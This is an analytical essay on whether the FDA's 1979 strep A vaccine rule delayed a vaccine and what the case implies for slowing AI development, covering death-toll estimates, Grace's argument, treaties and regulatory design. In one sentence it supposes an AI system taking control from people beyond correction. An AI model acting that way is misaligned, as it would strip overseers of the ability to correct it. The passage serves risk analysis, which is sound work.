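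The clearest regulatory delay on record came from ordinary case-by-case review, not from the rule. ID Biomedical had planned to start testing the 26-type vaccine in children in 2005. According to BioCentury's *IDB gives vaccine updates* (2005), the FDA asked for much more information and follow-up from the adult trial first, and the company put off the children's trial until at least 2007. Given what had happened in Boston, the FDA's request was reasonable, and it would have been just as reasonable without the 1979 rule.

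### Twenty years without the rule

Trials at first became rarer after the rule's revocation took effect in June 2006, which suggests that the rule was not what had held the field back. Researchers enrolled 148 people in three trials between 1999 and 2005, while the rule was in force, and 46 people in two trials between the revocation and 2020.

The numbers are small, and a field that has lost a generation of researchers needs time to recover. But Dale's experience supports the same conclusion. He told Amsen that manufacturers had shown no interest in the 26-type vaccine and that he had hoped a trial of the 30-type version, StreptAnova, would persuade them. That vaccine completed phase 1 in 2020. It increased antibodies against 24 of the 30 types with no sign of autoimmunity, but manufacturers were no more interested than before. A phase 2 efficacy study was still awaiting funding in 2023,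 according to Walkinshaw and colleagues.

Other candidates have made a little progress. The Canadian trial of the conserved-peptide vaccines got its initial funding from a virology institute at the host university, according to the University of Alberta's *Researchers launch clinical trial for strep A vaccine* (2022). The trial finished in May 2025. StreptInCor, which Brazilian researchers first described in 2006, is in a combined phase 1 and 2 trial. Moderna is developing one mRNA vaccine with Dale and another, against five different surface proteins, with the University of Queensland.

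In late 2021, the American company Vaxcyte began preparing to apply for permission to test its vaccine in people, and it planned to announce a timetable in 2022. It had evidently not started human trials by the time *Recent Scientific Advancements towards a Vaccine against Group A Streptococcus*, a 2024 review, was written. Every vaccine the review lists as having reached human trials targets M protein, and Vaxcyte's candidate contains no M protein.

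No strep A vaccine was in phase 3 in June 2026, according to Morrison. The candidates waiting for phase 3 money have not been through a challenge trial either, although Australian researchers designed a safer method for one in 2021. These candidates therefore have less evidence of protection in people than Fox's vaccine had in 1973.

The rule probably delayed a vaccine by between nothing and a few years. The thirteen years between the trials expected in 1986 and the trial in Baltimore are a generous upper limit on the delay to human testing of the new peptides, because researchers needed part of that time to build a vaccine against several types. A candidate that had reached phase 1 a decade earlier might just have waited longer for a manufacturer. There is a substantial chance that the rule made no difference to the eventual date of a vaccine, though a more active field in the 1980s might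 have attracted sponsors sooner.

### Lives lost to delay

At a constant rate of roughly 500,000 deaths a year, strep A would have killed 13.7 million people during the 27.4 years the rule was in force. The rule would be responsible for all of those deaths only if a perfect vaccine had been ready in January 1979 and, without the rule, everyone in the world would have received it at once.

A better estimate multiplies four quantities:

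deaths from delay = years of delay the rule caused × yearly deaths × efficacy × coverage

A vaccine would save 125,000 lives a year if strep A otherwise killed 500,000 people a year, half the people at risk were vaccinated (50% coverage), and the vaccine prevented half of the strep A deaths among them (50% efficacy). These three inputs are illustrative.

| Delay caused by the rule | Deaths from delay |
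|---|---|
| 0 years | 0 |
| 2 years | 250,000 |
| 10 years | 1,250,000 |

The Institute of Medicine's *Vaccines for the 21st Century* (2000) assumed 75% effectiveness and 90% uptake for a strep A vaccine given to American infants. Using those figures would raise the estimated toll of a two-year delay to 675,000 deaths, though 90% uptake would be hard to achieve in many of the countries where most strep A deaths occur.

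Rheumatic heart disease takes decades to kill, so a vaccine given to children would reach its full effect slowly. The formula still works, because a two-year delay makes each stage of that rise happen two years later, and the total loss eventually equals the number of lives the vaccine would save in two years at full effect. This holds only if strep A would otherwise keep killing people at the same rate. If better housing and wider use of penicillin reduce deaths first, the loss is smaller. Since there is still no vaccine, most of the deaths from any delay have yet to happen.

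Even if the rule probably didn't delay a vaccine, the expected number of deaths from a delay can be large. For example, a 60% chance of no delay, a 30% chance of a two-year delay and a 10% chance of a ten-year delay give an expected delay of 1.6 years, or 200,000 deaths.

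## What the case shows about slowing AI

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, cites the strep A rule to argue that technology does not follow a fixed path. She is responding to the view that somebody will build anything feasible and valuable, so trying to slow AI for safety's sake is futile and extreme. Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, replies that people leave plenty of technologies unbuilt. Some are useless, and she puts AI that would destroy its makers in that class. She then lists technologies that she guesses are worth a lot of money but that people have slowed drastically out of concern about safety or ethics. The list begins with medical research, where her lead example is the FDA, which she says "banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 70s to the 2000s" although the disease was killing half a million people a year. It also includes nuclear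 power, human cloning, geoengineering and new recreational drugs.

Grace concludes that slowing technology out of "even probably-excessive caution" is common. She also cites penicillin, which was delayed even though nobody was trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace argues that if minor obstacles can hold up something so useful for eleven years, economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought" and people have a real choice about AI. She guesses that some slowing would be good, but her main point is that people should think about the choice.

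The documents support her dates, since the rule ran from January 1979 to June 2006. Her death toll is also reasonable, and lower than SAVAC's estimate for 2019. But the FDA very likely never meant to ban trials of purified vaccines, and it allowed one in Baltimore in 1999. It is also unfair to judge the officials by that death toll. They could not have weighed half a million deaths against the Boston cases in 1979, because that estimate dates from 2005 and estimates from the 1980s were far lower.

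Grace cites the rule as evidence that people can slow a technology. A foolish restriction would show this as well as a wise one, and Grace calls the rule "probably-excessive". But the argument works only if the rule slowed something, and the evidence that it did is weak.

Strep A could still belong on Grace's list even without a ban. Safety concerns led researchers to spend years looking for safer fragments of the M protein, and later led the FDA to delay the children's trial of Dale's 26-type vaccine. But the lack of money and commercial interest probably mattered more, which makes the case similar to penicillin. It therefore supports Grace's claim about weak economic forces better than her claim about a ban.

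### Who else uses the example

Few other people have brought strep A into the argument about AI, but the story of the ban was already circulating. In *Strep A bacteria kill a half-million people a year*, an article about rheumatic heart disease, Sohn (2019) wrote that the FDA "banned human testing" in 1979, "stalling momentum everywhere". In *America needs Operation Warp Speed for strep and other diseases*, an article in The Hill about public money for vaccines, Morrison wrote that the FDA had "effectively banned" such tests. Morrison now describes the rule as narrow.

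When an interviewer asked Grace whether people had ever slowed a technology that was actually dangerous, she gave a different example from strep A. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she described how biologists in the 1970s worried that gut bacteria carrying cancer genes might spread between people. They paused some experiments and agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference. Grace was unsure how dangerous the work had been, but Asilomar is a better precedent than strep A because the scientists paused deliberately, before anyone was hurt.

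AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which studies the general question, lists three investigated cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials) and about a dozen plausible ones, but not strep A vaccines. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. The best reason for doubt, which he also gives, is that much of this value would go to the public at large, so it is unclear how strongly any one company or government was tempted.

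Jeffrey Heninger, who did the case studies, argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation in one country can stop progress in an industry while the rest of society carries on. American companies started no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 2013, and countries that still build them use designs from before 1970. Heninger explains this by noting that most innovation in a field happens in one or a few cities, and that a cluster destroyed by regulation rarely re-forms abroad. Other countries find it much easier to copy an existing technology, so governments can prevent an invention more easily than they can stop it from spreading.

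The strep A case seems to show that one country's restriction can slow a technology worldwide, because nobody abroad took over when the Chicago trials ended. But foreign researchers faced the same scientific and financial obstacles as Americans, so the rule may not be the reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument more bluntly in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the FDA kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking bad ones, but they still cite it as proof that humanity can impede technology. They say it would be absurd to use that ability on medicine and housing but not on a machine that would kill everyone. These views are consistent, since regulation can slow technology even if regulators keep applying it to the wrong things. Grace, by contrast,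 noticed in her interview that people who call AI unstoppable are often the same people who complain about the FDA.

### How far the analogy holds

Current proposals for limiting AI are much more ambitious than a rule about vaccine ingredients. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers limiting the computing power used to train a model, keeping large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, and restricting some research, while still letting people use existing AI.

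The analogy is weakest on money. Korzekwa put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion in 2023, roughly 7,000 times the $14 million a year that Amsen reports for strep A research. Slight doubts about the FDA might stop a company from developing a vaccine that is barely worth making, but similar doubts about a regulator would hardly deter a company that expects to earn billions from AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds that few if any past technologies could have raised economic output tenfold, as AI might. The nearest parallels include the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which England failed to keep from spreading abroad.

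Heninger replies that politicians don't know AI will bring such growth. They know that companies have promised it, and promoters of other technologies make big promises too. *Explosive growth from AI automation* also accepts that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, and doubts only that it could hold growth to historical rates for several decades. Grace gives a good answer that doesn't depend on the strep A case. She thinks even a couple of years' delay could be valuable, because safety research would continue and public opinion can change quickly.

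The FDA can also stop a product by withholding approval, a power that AI regulators mostly lack. A vaccine developer needs the agency's permission before testing a vaccine in people and again before selling it. Korzekwa points out that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, which pushes them towards refusal.

An "FDA for AI" would need new powers to stop AI companies from using a new model internally or distributing it as software. Getting those powers would be politically difficult. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which opposes the idea, the Trump administration has refused from the start to treat AI as a risk to be contained.

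Governments could use hardware as the checkpoint instead. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large training runs need many of them. Inspectors would still have to distinguish a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine, which Korzekwa warns may be hard. Governments would also have to set up this checkpoint, whereas the FDA already had one in 1979.

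Other countries matter much more for AI than they did for strep A. If researchers in Brisbane had ignored the FDA and made a vaccine, they would have saved lives without endangering anyone in Boston. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes that AI far more capable than people would threaten everyone, wherever it was built. On that assumption, a ban would fail if a single group evaded it. The proposal also cites a trend of the computing needed for a given level of ability falling threefold each year. Over a five-year pause, that would be about a 240-fold drop, enough to let many smaller groups build a forbidden system.

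Heninger expects the trend to slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. Grace adds that countries with quite different cultures often settle on similar limits without a treaty. China, for instance, imprisoned the scientist who edited the genes of babies, even though genetic engineering might have made the country more competitive. Her example is an encouraging sign that deliberate restraint is possible, but AI might give a government a quick advantage over its rivals, which gene editing doesn't.

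The strep vaccine case differs from AI because governments did not fear a rival country's vaccine. *Agreements Have a Clock* treats slowing down alone as dangerous for a country because a rival may pull ahead. Grace replies that racing makes sense only if the winner is likely to survive. In her simple game, a player loses one unit by building the technology, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If the technology turns out to be catastrophic, both players lose ten units, whoever built it. She works through a 50% chance of catastrophe, and the same payoffs can be used to find the best choice at other levels of risk.

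| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Best choice if the rival builds | Best choice if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold back |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact thresholds mean little. But over a wide middle range, each side does best by copying the other, and both would be better off with an agreement they both trusted. *Agreements Have a Clock* also finds that mutual restraint can benefit both countries, as long as each would have time to respond if the other secretly went ahead.

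The strep A case provides no evidence on whether governments would keep an agreement to slow AI, and states' record of giving up weapons is mixed. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which they abandoned. But the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing treaties against them, as Heninger acknowledges.

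A deliberate limit also differs from an accidental chilling effect. If the 1979 rule deterred trials of purified vaccines, it probably did so because people misread it. Maas describes a close parallel in England, where for centuries people didn't build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Such mistakes last longest when nobody has enough at stake to check. AI companies would have their lawyers check at once, and many would build right up to the legal limit.

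Grace expects even ignorant regulation to slow a broad field, because she thinks obstruction takes little skill, just as it is easier to break a car than to make it run well. She may be right, but it also matters which work is slowed. Anyone the strep A rule deterred was probably working on purified vaccines, which the FDA's own advisers considered safer than the old mixtures. A vague AI law could similarly discourage a small university group that studies how to make models safe, while a large company hires lawyers and continues its work.

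### When a safety rule outlives its reasons

Morrison argues that the 1979 rule shows unclear regulations can block progress just as bad ones can. The strep A rule long outlasted its usefulness, and even a short delay to a vaccine could eventually lead to many deaths. Those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people a vaccine would have saved, whereas the three children in Boston are described in published case histories.

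The strep vaccine rule shows why some people worry that the case for slowing AI would also block beneficial technologies. Nearly every new medicine might do harm, and nobody can prove it safe in advance. The best reply is that caution should match the worst plausible outcome. A bad vaccine injures some of the people who receive it, and doctors can stop using it. If an AI system took control from people, they might be unable to correct the mistake. This reply will persuade only those who think such a disaster is reasonably likely, but it separates advanced AI from vaccines.

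Some proposals to slow AI include exemptions for medicine. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow medical AI under adequate oversight, and they suggest that a society worried about losing progress should build more nuclear plants and permit more medical experiments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would allow narrow AI for biology and medicine during a long moratorium.

The FDA left its advisers' distinction between purified and crude vaccines out of the strep A regulation, and a law restricting AI research could leave its exemptions similarly unclear. *The Closing Window* proposes restricting research that increases "general-purpose AI capabilities". A biologist training a large model on protein data might wonder whether that phrase covers her work, much as a vaccine developer in 1985 might have wondered whether purified M protein was a forbidden "derivative". Lawmakers could avoid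 much of this uncertainty by putting the exemptions in the law itself, with examples, and by requiring a named office to answer questions within a fixed time.

Regulators should also decide in advance when to review a limit. In the *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) model, restraint is valuable partly because it gives people time to learn whether a technology is too dangerous to develop further. Waiting also delays the technology's benefits, so a limit should come with a plan for finding out what regulators need to know. The 1979 rule had no such plan and no review date.

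An automatic expiry date would have suited the strep A rule, because the FDA could still have refused permission for any dangerous trial. It would be riskier for AI, because a limit might expire before anyone knew how to control the systems it had held back. It would be safer to require a public review every five years and keep the limit in place unless the regulator lifts it. On that schedule, the FDA would have had to justify the strep A rule five times before it published the revocation in 2005.
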